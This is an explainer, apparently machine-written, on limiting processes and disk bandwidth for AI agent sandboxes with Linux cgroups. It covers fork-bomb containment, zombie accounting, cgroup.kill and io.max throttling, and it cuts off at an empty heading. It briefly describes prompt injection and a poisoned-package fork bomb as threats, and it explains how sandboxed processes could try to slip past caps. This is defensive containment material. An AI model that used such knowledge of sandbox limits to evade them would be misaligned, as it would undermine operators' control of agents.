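# Process and disk bandwidth limits for AI agent sandboxes

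## Agent sandboxes, control groups and the two ways to exhaust a host

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run shell commands, edit files, install packages and execute programs it has just written. Operators usually confine these actions to an agent sandbox, which may be a container, a user-space kernel (a program between the sandbox and the Linux kernel that handles most of the sandbox's requests) or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly). The host is the physical or virtual machine underneath, and it often runs many sandboxes.

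Isolation of this kind keeps one agent away from another's files, but it does not by itself stop an agent from using up the kernel's supply of processes or the disk's capacity to serve requests, which all the agents share. Linux can limit a sandbox's use of both through control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and limits together.

### From a tool call to processes and disk requests

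A tool call is one action that the agent's model requests. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenHands. The model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The agent framework, the ordinary program around the model, parses the request and starts a subprocess inside the sandbox to carry it out. When the subprocess finishes, the framework returns the output to the model, which decides on the next step.

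A single request from the model can create many threads and disk operations. If the model asks to run a project's tests, the framework starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the runner may start one worker per processor core, each with several threads. Linux schedules each thread as a task, and each task takes an ID number from a finite supply. The workers also load libraries and source files, and the kernel must read from disk anything it does not already hold in memory. Most writes are buffered, which means they go to memory first and the kernel copies them to the disk later, a step called writeback. A test run can therefore keep the disk busy after it ends.

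NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing controls at the operating system level because an application can't monitor or restrain a subprocess once it has control. The application can only inspect the tool call and its arguments before execution. A filter on command names would approve "run the tests" whether the tests start four processes or forty thousand. The kernel is better placed to enforce limits because every new process and disk request passes through it, whichever program made it.

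### What a sandbox sees and what it consumes

Containers rely on two kernel mechanisms. Namespaces limit what a process can see, and control groups limit the resources it can use. *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of UT Austin course slides, demonstrates namespaces with a shell running in a new process namespace. Inside that namespace the shell has process ID 1, and when it tries to kill process 4242 on the host, the kernel returns a "no such process" error.

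But the host's kernel still runs that shell, and every process the shell starts draws on the same supply as the host's own services. Similarly, a container can have a private view of the file tree while its files sit on the same physical disk as everyone else's. A sandbox with flawless namespaces but no limits can therefore still take the host down.

Control groups form a tree. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's own documentation of the current version, sets out the basic rules: every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. An administrator creates a group by creating a directory, normally somewhere under /sys/fs/cgroup, and the kernel fills the directory with small files that report usage and hold limits. On a host that runs agents, a sensible tree has this shape:

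```
/sys/fs/cgroup          root group (has no limit files)
├── system.slice        host services: logging, remote login, ...
└── sandboxes           parent group: limits on all sandboxes together
    ├── sandbox-1       limits on one agent's sandbox
    ├── sandbox-2
    └── sandbox-3
```

A parent group's limit applies to everything beneath it, and no setting further down can loosen it. The children's limits may add up to more than the parent allows, which Heo calls over-commitment. For example, ten sandboxes could each be allowed 1,000 tasks under a parent that allows 4,000 in total. Any one of them could then reach 1,000, but none could start a new task once they held 4,000 between them. The sandboxes' own limits protect them from one another, and the parent's limit protects the host's services from all of them combined. With over-commitment, however, a sandbox far below its own limit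 may be unable to start a task because its neighbours have used up the parent's allowance.

Shell commands, custom programs, management daemons such as systemd (which starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions) and container tools such as Docker can all write the limit files (Kerrisk, 2023, *Control Groups (cgroups)*). For an agent sandbox, the container tool usually writes them when it creates the container. The agent should not be able to write them. Heo's rule is that the limit files in a group's directory belong to the parent, because they divide the parent's resources. An operator may hand a subtree to a less privileged user, who can then create further groups and split the allowance among them, but the operator must not give that user write access to the files that set the allowance.

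A new control group does not limit anything by default. Each controller, the part of the system that handles one resource, is inactive until someone enables it for child groups, and limits such as the one on the number of processes start at "max", which means no limit.

All of this describes version 2 of control groups. Kerrisk dates version 1 to January 2008, and version 2 became official in March 2016 with Linux 4.5. Version 1 let each controller have its own tree, so a sandbox could be in one group for memory and a different one for disk traffic. Heo reports that this made cooperation between controllers impossible or at least very cumbersome, since their trees could have different shapes. This was a serious problem for disk limits, because to charge a buffered write to the right sandbox, the kernel has to connect the memory that held the data with the later disk request. For that, the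 memory and disk controllers have to group processes consistently, which they can do in version 2 because they share one tree.

The process controller depends less on the change to version 2. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *cgroups* page dates it to Linux 4.3, before version 2 became official, and lists it among the version 1 controllers. Fedora was the first distribution to make version 2 the default, in October 2019. Docker added support in 2020, and Debian and Ubuntu switched in 2021. Some hosts still run both versions, but a controller can serve only one at a time, so if the disk controller is missing from the version 2 tree, version 1 may still be using it.

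### No new process, or a disk that keeps everyone waiting

The simplest way to run out of processes is a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can start no more. Heo's reason for a separate process controller is that a fork bomb will probably use up the available tasks before it reaches any memory limit.

On the host, programs that are already running may continue, but anything that needs a new process fails, typically with the message "Resource temporarily unavailable". Kerrisk demonstrates this safely in a group limited to five processes. The shell and four sleeping programs reach the limit, and the next attempt to start a process fails. He then has to read the group's counter from a different shell, because the first cannot start even the tiny program that prints a file. On a host without limits, it may be impossible to open another shell, because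 a new login also needs new processes.

A machine can become unusable long before it runs out of process slots. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, an engineer describes a 48 GB Mac with about 11,000 processes on it. The processors ran at 100%, the process viewer took tens of seconds to load, and an ordinary restart failed, so he cut the power. He had raised the Mac's process limit to 16,000 for machine-learning work, so it had not yet blocked any new processes.

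Storage saturation occurs when a disk has more requests than it can serve, so every user's requests wait. It produces no characteristic error. A database query on the host that normally takes milliseconds takes seconds, and a shell accepts a command but then hangs while it loads the program from disk. The processors may be nearly idle, which can lead an administrator to look for the cause in the wrong place. A disk has limits on both bytes per second and requests per second (IOPS). A sandbox can reach the byte limit first by copying one huge archive, or the request limit first by scanning a hundred thousand tiny files.

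A disk has no exact saturation point. An example configuration in Heo's documentation treats a disk as saturated when the 95th percentile of read times exceeds 75 milliseconds or that of write times exceeds 150. The same document mentions solid-state drives that accept writes at full speed for a while and then stall completely for several seconds, so a short test may miss the problem. Each group also has a file, io.pressure, in which the kernel reports how much time the group's processes lose waiting for the disk. This is a more direct sign of saturation than the volume of traffic.

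### Buggy programs, repetitive agents and hostile code

Most runaway programs are probably mistakes. Agents write a good deal of code that no human reads before it runs, and some of it has loops that never end or searches that grow without bound. Rodionov (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, which tested OpenAI's Codex agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract games whose rules the player has to work out. In most variants of the study, the agent had to write and maintain a simulator of each game and a program that used it to plan moves. Up to 18 playthroughs ran at once in Docker containers on one virtual machine with 64 GiB of memory.

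Rodionov capped the address space of each process at 6,000,000 KiB, or about 5.7 GiB, to protect that host against what the paper calls "rare runaway memory allocations". Rodionov did not report how rare they were or record peak memory per container, so the study gives no failure rate. Still, Rodionov had no special interest in resource limits and found the risk real enough to guard against.

The cap was set with ulimit, a shell command whose memory setting applies to each process separately, so every process the agent started inherited the full allowance. Eighteen processes at the cap would together use about 103 GiB, well over what the machine had. The setting stops a single program from growing too large, which was the stated worry, but it doesn't limit the combined memory of many modest programs. A control group can, because it counts the memory of all the processes in the sandbox together.

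An agent can also exhaust a host with commands that are harmless on their own. Zheng and colleagues recorded up to 56 consecutive retries of the same test command in their coding tasks. If each run ends before the next begins, the number of processes doesn't grow, so a process cap won't stop the retries. But the disk may get the same load 56 times, and any helper processes that failed runs leave behind do accumulate.

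Hostile code is the rarest of the three causes and the hardest to plan for. It can arrive by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the model follows that text as an instruction. The sources NVIDIA lists are malicious repositories, pull requests, agent configuration files and responses from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Hostile code can also arrive inside a software package, without any prompt injection.

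The 11,000 processes on the Mac came by the second route. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that someone had uploaded a poisoned version of litellm, a library that gives programs access to many providers' models, and that a plugin in the code editor Cursor fetched it automatically. The malware was meant to steal credentials. It ran whenever Python started and then started Python itself, so it multiplied. FutureSearch considers the resulting fork bomb a bug. In *Malware Ran on My Mac Today*, yhc509, a blogger hit by the same attack, reports finding over a thousand Python processes and being unable to open a new shell. Both machines were personal Macs, outside any Linux sandbox, so the episode is evidence of how such code reaches an agent's tools, but not of how well control groups would have contained it.

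The incident is also evidence that buggy and hostile code look alike from the host. The timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) puts the forced reboot at 11:09 and the identification of the malware at 11:40. For much of that half hour, the engineer's assistant, Claude Code, kept attributing the processes to a runaway loop of its own. A kernel limit is useful largely because it works without a diagnosis. The cause still affects how far to trust the limit, because hostile code, unlike a buggy program, might search for a path that the limit does not cover.

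### Refusal, delay and share

Linux offers three kinds of control over these resources, and they feel quite different from inside the sandbox.

A process cap is set in a file named pids.max. When a control group has reached its cap, the kernel rejects any request for a new task and returns an error. A program can handle that error, retry or crash. The error message may well appear in the tool's output and lead the model to try again.

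A bandwidth cap, set in the file io.max, limits a control group's bytes or requests per second to one disk. The kernel makes requests above the limit wait, so the program still gets all its data without an error, but later, as though the disk were slower. If the framework puts a time limit on tool calls, a delayed command may time out, with no hint to the agent of the reason.

Each group has a weight between 1 and 10,000, with 100 as the default, and the groups using the disk at a given moment divide its time in proportion to their weights. With weights of 100, 100 and 200, three busy sandboxes get a quarter, a quarter and a half of the disk's time. If the third becomes idle, the other two get half each. Engineers call such a control work-conserving because other groups can use the capacity that one leaves idle. A bandwidth cap is not work-conserving, because a sandbox capped at 50 MB per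 second cannot exceed that rate even when the disk is otherwise idle.

Differences between the two resources partly explain the match. More disk time becomes available every second, so a request that waits will get its turn. A task keeps its process slot until it ends, and a server process may never end, so a program made to wait for a free slot could wait forever. The kernel also could not redistribute slots by weight when a new sandbox arrives without killing running tasks. Heo notes that weights usually suit stateless resources, and a running process holds a lot of state.

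A deadline on each tool call is a useful addition to these controls but a poor substitute for them. According to UT Austin's slides, a timeout alone prevents neither memory exhaustion nor a fork bomb. A fork bomb can fill the process table in far less time than a normal test suite takes to run, so a deadline long enough for the tests would not protect the host.

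## How a process cap stops a fork bomb

A Linux program starts a new process with the system call fork, which copies the caller, and a new thread with clone, which lets the copy share the original's memory. Both calls run the same kernel routine, which contains the process controller's check. The check therefore applies to every copy a fork bomb tries to make, whatever language it is written in and whichever user runs it.

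### One request for a new task

Aleksa Sarai's *Process number limiting controller for cgroups* (2015) is the kernel source file that implements the check. Suppose sandbox-1 has a process cap of 512 and holds 300 tasks, and its parent group, sandboxes, has a cap of 4,000 and holds 3,200. A program in sandbox-1 then calls fork.

1. The kernel adds one to sandbox-1's count and compares the result, 301, with 512.
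2. It moves up to the parent, adds one to the count there and compares 3,201 with 4,000.
3. The next group up is the root, which has neither a count nor a cap, so the kernel goes on to create the process.

If the parent had already held 4,000 tasks, the second comparison would have failed. The kernel would have undone both additions, and fork would have returned EAGAIN, the error code that programs print as "Resource temporarily unavailable". If sandbox-1 had been full, the kernel would have stopped at the first comparison without changing the parent's count.

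The kernel adds a new task to the group's count before comparing the count with the cap. If it compared first, two processors could both read a count of 511 under a cap of 512 and both allow a new task, leaving the group with 513. The addition is atomic, meaning no other processor can interfere partway through, so one processor gets 512 and the other gets 513, and the request that gets 513 fails. This makes the cap exact for new tasks even when hundreds of processes call fork at once, as they do in a fork bomb.

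The method makes pids.peak slightly less accurate. The file holds the highest count a group has reached, which can include an attempt that a group further up then refused. Sarai calls this tolerable in the source comments. The kernel also takes no lock when an operator changes pids.max, so a fork already under way when the cap comes down may still succeed.

The kernel still counts the processes in a group whose pids.max is "max" and compares the count with the limit. It stores "max" as one more than the largest process number it can ever issue, so the comparison always passes. An operator can therefore read a sandbox's current process count from pids.current before setting a cap.

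The kernel checks the cap of every group up the tree, so a child group cannot loosen its parent's cap. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, a shell in a child group set to "max" cannot run a pipeline of two commands because the parent group is capped at two tasks.

### Threads, moved processes and dead processes

The cap counts threads, as Heo notes, so a build server with 80 threads counts as 80 toward the limit, even though an ordinary process listing shows it on one line. In the group's directory, cgroup.procs lists processes and cgroup.threads lists threads, so the second file shows an operator what is filling a sandbox.

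The cap applies only to the creation of tasks. When someone moves an existing process into a group, the kernel adds it to the count without checking the cap, so the count can exceed the cap. This also happens when an operator lowers the cap below the current count. The kernel doesn't kill anything to get back under the limit, but it refuses all new tasks until enough old ones have ended. The kernel documentation's example sets the cap to 1 and then to 0 while a shell is running. The shell survives both changes but can't start any commands.

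An operator can enter a sandbox that has reached its process cap by using a tool that starts a process outside and then moves it in, although that process can't start any others. A tool that creates the process inside the sandbox's group, with the clone option CLONE_INTO_CGROUP, gets EAGAIN, because in Sarai's code the kernel charges a new task to the group it will live in.

A sandboxed process cannot escape the cap by moving to another cgroup, as long as the operator has set permissions properly. Under Heo's rules, an unprivileged process can move a task only if it has write access to the cgroup.procs file of the closest common ancestor of the source and destination cgroups. For a move out of the sandbox, that ancestor lies outside the part of the tree that the sandbox controls.

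Dead processes can also use up the cap. When a process ends, the kernel keeps a small record of it, including its exit status, until the parent process collects that status, which is called reaping. A dead process that has not yet been reaped is called a zombie. It uses no processor time and almost no memory, but it keeps its process number and counts toward pids.max.

The kernel's developers needed two corrections to count exited tasks properly. The first version of the controller subtracted a task from the count as soon as it exited. In an early *cgroup* patch, Heo called this "completely broken" because zombies escaped the limit while they still held process numbers. His fix kept each task on the count until the kernel freed its data structures, but the kernel delays that step, so tasks stayed on the count too long. Nesterov showed the result in a *cgroup/pids* patch from January 2019,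 using a group capped at two tasks. A program that repeatedly started one child and waited for it to end soon hit the cap, although it never had more than one child at a time. Since that patch, the count falls when the kernel releases the process number.

The rule is sensible, but it causes trouble in some containers. If a process's parent exits first, the kernel normally hands the orphan to the process with ID 1, which on an ordinary Linux system is a program built to reap orphans. In a container with its own process namespace, process 1 is whatever the container tool started first. That may be a shell script, a placeholder that sleeps forever or the agent's tool server, any of which may fail to reap orphans.

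Suppose such a sandbox has a cap of 512 and 40 live tasks, and every tool call leaves two orphans that later exit. The sandbox can't start new tasks after 236 tool calls, because (512 − 40) / 2 = 236. A long agent session could reach that number without any fault in the agent's own code. An operator can recognise the problem by comparing pids.current with cgroup.threads, since Heo notes that zombies do not appear in cgroup.procs. If pids.current is at 512 and cgroup.threads lists only 40 tasks, the other 472 are probably zombies. Killing them has no effect. The remedy is to restart the container with a small orphan-reaping init program as its first process.

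### Reading the refusals in pids.events

A program that gets EAGAIN can't tell from the error alone which limit it has hit. The "max" entry in the file pids.events helps because it counts refusals. But the meaning of that entry has changed, so a monitoring script written for one meaning can give misleading results under the other.

In the older version of Sarai's source, the kernel recorded a refusal in the group of the task that called fork, even when the full cap belonged to a group further up. Michal Koutný, who changed this, wrote in a commit message to the Linux kernel documentation that the old method separated the notification from the limit that caused it. Recent kernels record the refusal in the group whose cap was full and in every group above it. The table shows how this applies to a failed fork in sandbox-1.

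| Cap that was full | Older meaning: "max" rises in | Newer meaning: "max" rises in |
|---|---|---|
| sandbox-1's own | sandbox-1 | sandbox-1 and sandboxes |
| the parent's, while sandbox-1 had room | sandbox-1 | sandboxes only |

The newer meaning exists only in version 2 of control groups, and an operator can switch back to the older one with the mount option `pids_localevents`. Under the newer meaning, an alarm based only on the sandboxes' own files will miss every refusal caused by the parent's cap. Users will see commands fail while their sandboxes' counters stay at zero, so the operator should monitor the parent's file as well. The parent's `pids.events.local` file leaves out refusals caused by caps further down the tree, so it shows whether the parent's own cap was reached.

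The kernel signals a change to any of these files, so a monitor can wait for the signal instead of reading the file repeatedly. The kernel also logs "fork rejected by pids controller in", followed by the group's path, but only the first time it refuses a task in a given group, so a fork bomb can't flood the log. The path is that of the group that called fork, even when the cap that was reached belongs to a parent group.

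### Doubling and the need for a parent cap

Suppose a fork bomb starts as one task, and every task makes one copy of itself in each generation. After n generations there are 2ⁿ tasks, or 512 after 9 generations, 32,768 after 15 and 4,194,304 after 22.

The last two numbers are common limits on how many process IDs a host can assign. Linux has long used 32,768 as its default, and many 64-bit distributions now raise it to 4,194,304, the most the kernel allows. The higher limit is 128 times as large, but the bomb reaches it only seven generations later. If each generation took 10 milliseconds, the bomb would reach the lower limit in 150 milliseconds and the higher one in 220.

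Real fork bombs grow more slowly than this because the number of processors limits how many copies can start at once. After the first few generations, growth is closer to linear than exponential. If a host could start 20,000 processes per second, the bomb would need more than a second and a half to reach 32,768, which is still too fast for a person to react. With a process cap of 512, the bomb can make at most 511 copies of itself, and fewer if the sandbox has other tasks.

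Caps on individual sandboxes can still add up to more than the host can spare. If 64 sandboxes each have a cap of 512, together they can hold 64 × 512 = 32,768 tasks, which would use up the smaller supply.

Sandboxes for AI agents are more likely than it might seem to reach their process caps at once, even 64 of them, because operators often run many copies of the same agent on similar tasks, from the same container image and with the same packages. A release like the poisoned version of litellm could start a fork bomb in every sandbox that installed it within a few minutes.

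If the parent cgroup, `sandboxes`, has a `pids.max` of 24,000, the host keeps at least 8,768 process numbers for everything else. If 46 sandboxes reach their own caps, they hold 23,552 tasks between them, and the remaining 18 have to share 448.

An operator could instead give each of the 64 sandboxes a cap of 375, which adds up to 24,000. No sandbox could then use another's share, but each would have a lower cap even when the host was almost empty. Over-commitment seems better for agents, because they need many processes only in short bursts, provided that someone watches the parent's count.

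### Per-user and host-wide limits

Linux had limits on the number of processes long before it had control groups. The best known is RLIMIT_NPROC, which a shell sets with `ulimit -u`. The kernel compares this limit with the number of tasks that belong to the caller's user ID on the whole host, whereas the memory setting that Rodionov used applies to each process separately.

RLIMIT_NPROC is a poor fit for sandboxes because it counts processes by user ID. Suppose ten containers run their programs under user ID 1000, each with a limit of 1,000 processes. All ten share one count, so a fork bomb in one container can bring it to 1,000 and prevent the other nine from starting new processes. The operator can avoid this by giving every sandbox a different user ID on the host, either directly or through user namespaces, which map the IDs inside a container to different ones outside.

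The kernel also does not apply RLIMIT_NPROC to root or to processes with certain administrative privileges. Many container images run their programs as root by default, and the limit does nothing for them unless a user namespace maps that root user to an ordinary one. A process cap applies to every user, so root inside the sandbox also gets EAGAIN when it tries to exceed the cap.

Two further limits apply to the whole host. pid_max sets the range of process numbers, and threads-max limits the total number of tasks. By default, the kernel sets threads-max so that the basic memory for all tasks takes at most an eighth of the machine's RAM. With 64 GiB of RAM and a 16 KiB kernel stack per task, that is about 524,000 tasks, so the host would reach threads-max long before a pid_max of 4,194,304.

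| Limit | What the kernel counts | Who shares the allowance | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pids.max | tasks in a control group and below it | one sandbox, or all sandboxes under a parent | processes that someone moves into the group |
| RLIMIT_NPROC | tasks of one user ID | every sandbox that runs under that ID | root and some privileged processes |
| threads-max | all tasks on the host | everyone | none |
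| pid_max | process numbers in use on the host | everyone | none |

The host-wide limits keep the kernel from running out of room, but they don't distinguish between a sandbox and the login service. They can also be far too high to keep a machine usable. The Mac in the litellm incident was barely responding at about 11,000 processes, a third of the smaller of Linux's two common pid_max values.

RLIMIT_NPROC is still worth setting as a backup on a host where control groups are unavailable or where an operator might forget to enable the controller. But all four limits produce EAGAIN, so setting more of them makes it harder to find which one caused a failure. If a fork fails and the "max" count in pids.events has not risen at any level from the sandbox up to the parent, the cause is probably one of the other three limits.

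### A sandbox at its cap

After a fork bomb reaches its sandbox's process cap, the host can still start processes. The bomb can't use up the process allowances for logging, remote login or the other sandboxes. Inside the sandbox, programs that were already running continue, including the bomb.

The fork bomb's 500 or so copies keep calling fork, and every call fails. Each failed call still takes significant processor time, because the kernel checks the cap only after copying most of what the new process would need, and it then has to discard that work. A sandbox at its cap can therefore keep all of the host's processors busy while its task count stays the same.

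The CPU controller deals with this part of the problem. Heo describes a weight that divides processor time among sandboxes, as the disk weight does for disk time, regardless of how many tasks each sandbox has. Without the controller, the kernel divides time among individual tasks, so a neighbour with 8 busy tasks competing against 512 would get about 1.5% of the processors (8 / 520 ≈ 0.015). Heo also describes the file cpu.max, which can set a fixed ceiling. The line "200000 100000" allows a group 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds, the equivalent of two processors.

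At this point the sandbox is nearly useless to the agent. The framework tries to start a shell for the next tool call and gets EAGAIN. Tool calls to list the processes or kill the bomb fail in the same way. A shell that was already open can still run its built-in commands, such as kill.

Waiting doesn't help much either. When another task in the sandbox ends, hundreds of copies of the bomb try to take the freed process slot, while the framework tries once. The process cap has contained the bomb, but something outside the sandbox has to remove it.

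### Why killing processes one by one fails

An administrator can't stop a fork bomb by reading the list of processes in cgroup.procs and killing each one, for the same reason that waiting fails. Whenever a process dies, a surviving one replaces it with a new process that isn't on the list. By the time the administrator has killed every process on the list, the sandbox may again hold 512 tasks.

A faster script shortens the time between reading and killing but doesn't eliminate it. wahern (2018), in *Killing processes that don't want to die*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that the processes can also be forking in a loop, and that making loops faster doesn't fix this kind of race. The script may also kill an unrelated process, because Linux reuses process numbers and may reassign one between the reading and the killing.

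In the same discussion, grawity (2018), in *Killing processes that don't want to die*, suggested lowering the group's process limit to 1 before killing anything. This works much better because a limit below the current count stops every new fork, and each kill then shrinks the group. A fork that had already passed the check can still finish, so the script must keep rereading the list until it is empty.

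An operator can also freeze the group before killing it. Writing "1" to cgroup.freeze stops every process in the group and in the groups below it until someone writes "0". The frozen processes use no processor time, but they still count toward the process cap and keep their memory. Freezing is most useful when the operator wants to inspect the processes first, for instance because the code may be hostile. Identifying the malware in the litellm incident took half an hour, and a sandbox can stay frozen that long without harming its neighbours.

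Freezing is less attractive for routine clean-up. Lennart Poettering, one of the creators of systemd, explained why in the discussion where zblaxell had raised the matter (*A "kill" button for control groups*, 2021). The manager has to request the freeze, wait for the kernel to report that it is complete, send the kill signals, unfreeze the group and wait again. A process in the middle of a slow system call can delay the whole sequence for a long time.

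zblaxell argued that a process could dodge a simple killing script by moving between groups that its user controls. Another reader, Cyberax, replied that systemd would kill processes faster than they could move, and that the problem was theoretical. That may be true of an ordinary service that has crashed, but an operator who runs code no one has read has more reason to want a method that does not depend on winning that race.

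### Killing the whole group with cgroup.kill

Since Linux 5.14, an operator can kill every process in a group, and in all groups below it, by writing "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file. The kernel then sends each process SIGKILL, which a process cannot catch or ignore. In the *cgroup* patch that introduced the file, Brauner (2021) named fork bombs as one reason for its design.

The difficult case is a process that is forking when the order arrives, because its child may not be on the kernel's list yet. In Brauner's version, the kernel set a "kill" mark on the group, sent the signal to every process it found and then removed the mark. At the end of each fork, the kernel killed the new child if the group had the mark. Brauner also added a kernel test that runs a fork bomb in a group and kills it. The bomb is mild, since it forks only twice, turning one process into four, and then waits.

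This protection, which Brauner's patch described as "robust enough", had a gap. Heo later noticed that a child could survive if its fork passed the last check for a pending signal just before the kill began and reached the check for the mark just after the kernel had removed the mark. Butt (2025), in a *cgroup* patch of 30 January, closed the gap by replacing the mark with a number that goes up by one at every kill. The kernel records the number when a fork starts and kills the child if the number has changed by the end of the fork.

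Butt considered a simpler fix that would have made the kill wait for all forks in progress. He rejected it because operators tend to use cgroup.kill in emergencies such as a memory shortage, when they don't want to risk another delay. He marked the patch for all stable kernels from 5.14 onward, so a host with current updates should have it.

On a host without the patch, one surviving copy is enough to refill the sandbox, and at one doubling per generation it would need only nine generations to do so. The clean-up should therefore end with a check. The file cgroup.events contains the entry "populated", which is 1 while the group or any group below it has a live process, and 0 afterwards. From a shell on the host, the whole procedure for sandbox-1 looks like this:

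```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/sandboxes/sandbox-1
cat pids.current pids.max     # is the sandbox at its cap?
echo 1 > cgroup.freeze        # optional: stop everything and inspect it
echo 1 > cgroup.kill          # kill every process in the group
cat cgroup.events             # repeat the kill until "populated 0"
```

The operator doesn't need to thaw a frozen group before killing it, because SIGKILL also works on frozen processes. The shell that runs these commands must be outside the sandbox's group. Otherwise it may be unable to start cat, and the kill would end the shell too. The process cap should stay in place until the group is empty, because it limits how many processes a survivor can create.

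An older method works for many containers. If a container has its own process namespace, an operator on the host can kill the container's first process, and the kernel then kills everything else in that namespace. Brauner lists the cases this misses, including containers that share a process namespace with the host or with each other, and helper processes that belong to the container's control group but not to its namespace. cgroup.kill kills every process in the control group, regardless of namespace.

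Neither method is always instant. A process waiting inside the kernel for a disk request usually can't act on SIGKILL until the request completes. On a host with a saturated disk, a sandbox may still contain processes for some time after the operator has killed it, and they count toward the process cap until they are gone.

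## How a bandwidth cap slows reads and writes

When a sandbox exceeds its bandwidth cap, the kernel holds the excess requests in memory, where they take up no room in the disk's own queue. The cap applies immediately to reads that need the disk and to direct writes, which skip the kernel's memory cache. Buffered writes reach the disk later and follow more complicated rules.

The cap doesn't slow reads that the kernel can serve from memory, because they never reach the block layer, the part of the kernel between the file systems and the disk drivers. A second run of the same tests may therefore be much faster than the first.

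### Four limits for each disk

The file io.max holds one line per disk, which starts with the disk's device number. Heo lists four fields:

| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| rbps | bytes read per second |
| wbps | bytes written per second |
| riops | read requests per second |
| wiops | write requests per second |

The following command, run on the host in sandbox-1's directory, allows 100 MiB and 1,000 requests per second in each direction:

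```
echo "259:0 rbps=104857600 wbps=104857600 riops=1000 wiops=1000" > io.max
```

The kernel counts reads and writes separately, so this sandbox could move 200 MiB per second in total. Any field the operator leaves out keeps its old value, and setting a field to "max" removes that limit.

Version 1 of control groups has a separate file for each limit, such as blkio.throttle.read_bps_device. Writing 0 to one of these files removes its limit, but io.max rejects 0 with an error, so a script written for version 1 needs other changes besides new file names.

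### Finding the disk behind a sandbox

A device number has two parts, major and minor, and the right one is not always obvious. Inside a container, the root file system usually appears as "overlay", a merged view of several directories with no disk of its own. The operator has to find out where those directories are on the host. With Docker they are often under /var/lib/docker, and two standard tools trace that path to a disk:

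```
findmnt -n -o SOURCE --target /var/lib/docker
/dev/mapper/vg0-containers

lsblk -s -o NAME,MAJ:MIN,TYPE /dev/mapper/vg0-containers
NAME             MAJ:MIN  TYPE
vg0-containers   253:2    lvm
└─nvme0n1p3      259:3    part
  └─nvme0n1      259:0    disk
```

In this example, the files are on a logical volume, which occupies a partition of a solid-state drive. The kernel does not accept a partition's number in io.max, so the remaining options are the numbers of the logical volume (253:2) and the drive (259:0). Either can work, because throttling happens in the generic block layer and, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *blkio controller*, applies to both physical disks and layered devices such as logical volumes.

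The physical disk is usually the better place for the cap because the sandboxes share it. A cap on one volume doesn't limit a sandbox's traffic to a second volume on the same drive. However, a cap on the physical disk works only if the layers above it pass on the identity of the group that made each request. Logical volumes generally do this, but layers that create new requests, such as software RAID with parity, may not, and the kernel then counts the traffic toward the root group.

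An operator can check that a cap is working by timing a read of a file of known size from inside the sandbox, bypassing the cache. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Block IO Controller*, a direct read of 4,194,304 bytes under a cap of 1,048,576 bytes per second takes 4.0001 seconds, almost exactly the expected four. In the blog post *Using Cgroups v2 to limit system I/O resources*, a cap of 1 MB per second held direct writes to 1.0 MB per second.

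A network file system such as NFS has no local disk device, so io.max can't limit it.

### One read under a cap of 100 MiB per second

The current version of the Linux kernel's *blk throttle* source file divides time into slices of a tenth of a second, so a cap of 100 MiB per second allows 10 MiB per slice. Suppose a program in sandbox-1 is reading a large file in 1 MiB requests and has read 10 MiB in the first 20 milliseconds of a slice. It then requests another 1 MiB.

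1. The kernel adds the new request to what the group has already used, which makes 11 MiB.
2. It compares this with the allowance of 10 MiB and finds an excess of 1 MiB.
3. It puts the request in the group's queue and works out the wait.
4. When the wait is over, it takes the request off the queue and passes it to the parent group's check, or to the disk if no cap remains.

The wait is the excess divided by the permitted rate, plus whatever is left of the current slice:

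wait = 1 MiB ÷ 100 MiB/s + 80 ms = 10 ms + 80 ms = 90 ms

The request leaves the queue 110 milliseconds after the slice began, which is how long 11 MiB should take at 100 MiB per second.

If the group also has a request cap, the kernel checks the byte cap first and then the request cap, and the request has to pass both. If a request is too large for the disk to handle whole, the kernel splits it, counting its bytes once but each piece as a separate request.

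Each group has one queue for reads and one for writes on each disk, and the kernel serves each queue in order of arrival. If a data-processing script in the sandbox has 500 MiB of reads waiting under the cap, and the agent then runs a small command whose program file is not in memory, the command waits about five seconds behind the script. A backlog of writes would not delay the command in this way, because writes have their own queue.

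### Bursts and requests that pass over the limit

The kernel lets a group use a slice's whole allowance at once. At 110 milliseconds the second slice has begun, so the group's total allowance has risen to 20 MiB, and nine more requests can immediately follow the delayed one. The sandbox's traffic therefore reaches the disk in bursts of about 10 MiB, ten times a second. A solid-state drive that reads 2 GB per second takes about 5 milliseconds to handle each burst. A hard disk that reads 250 MiB per second takes 40 milliseconds, and a neighbour's request that arrives as a burst begins may have to wait that long.

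Heo's documentation says only that the kernel allows temporary bursts. These stay small because unused allowance expires, so a sandbox that has been idle for an hour starts with a fresh slice. However, the kernel keeps up to one extra slice in its accounting to make up for late timers, so a burst can somewhat exceed 10 MiB.

Shorter slices would make the traffic smoother but use more processor time, as Li noted in a *blk-throttle* patch that made the slice length adjustable. They also caused problems at very low caps. Some kernels used slices of a fiftieth of a second for solid-state drives, and Roeck's *block/blk-throttle* patch (2025) reports that groups capped at 65,536 bytes per second then got less than that, presumably because of rounding. At that cap, a slice allows only about 1,300 bytes, less than a single 4 KiB request. The patch restored slices of a tenth of a second for all disks,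 and Axboe (2025), who maintains the block layer, applied it in November 2025. Slice length should make little difference at caps high enough for an agent to work with.

Some requests skip the queue even when the group is over its limit. These are mainly reads and writes of file-system metadata, such as directory entries, and swapping, in which the kernel moves memory to disk. A metadata update may hold a lock that other sandboxes need, so if the kernel delayed it, sandboxes within their own limits would have to wait too. The kernel sends such a request straight to the disk but still counts it toward the group's limit, and the group's later requests wait longer to compensate.

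### Caps further up the tree

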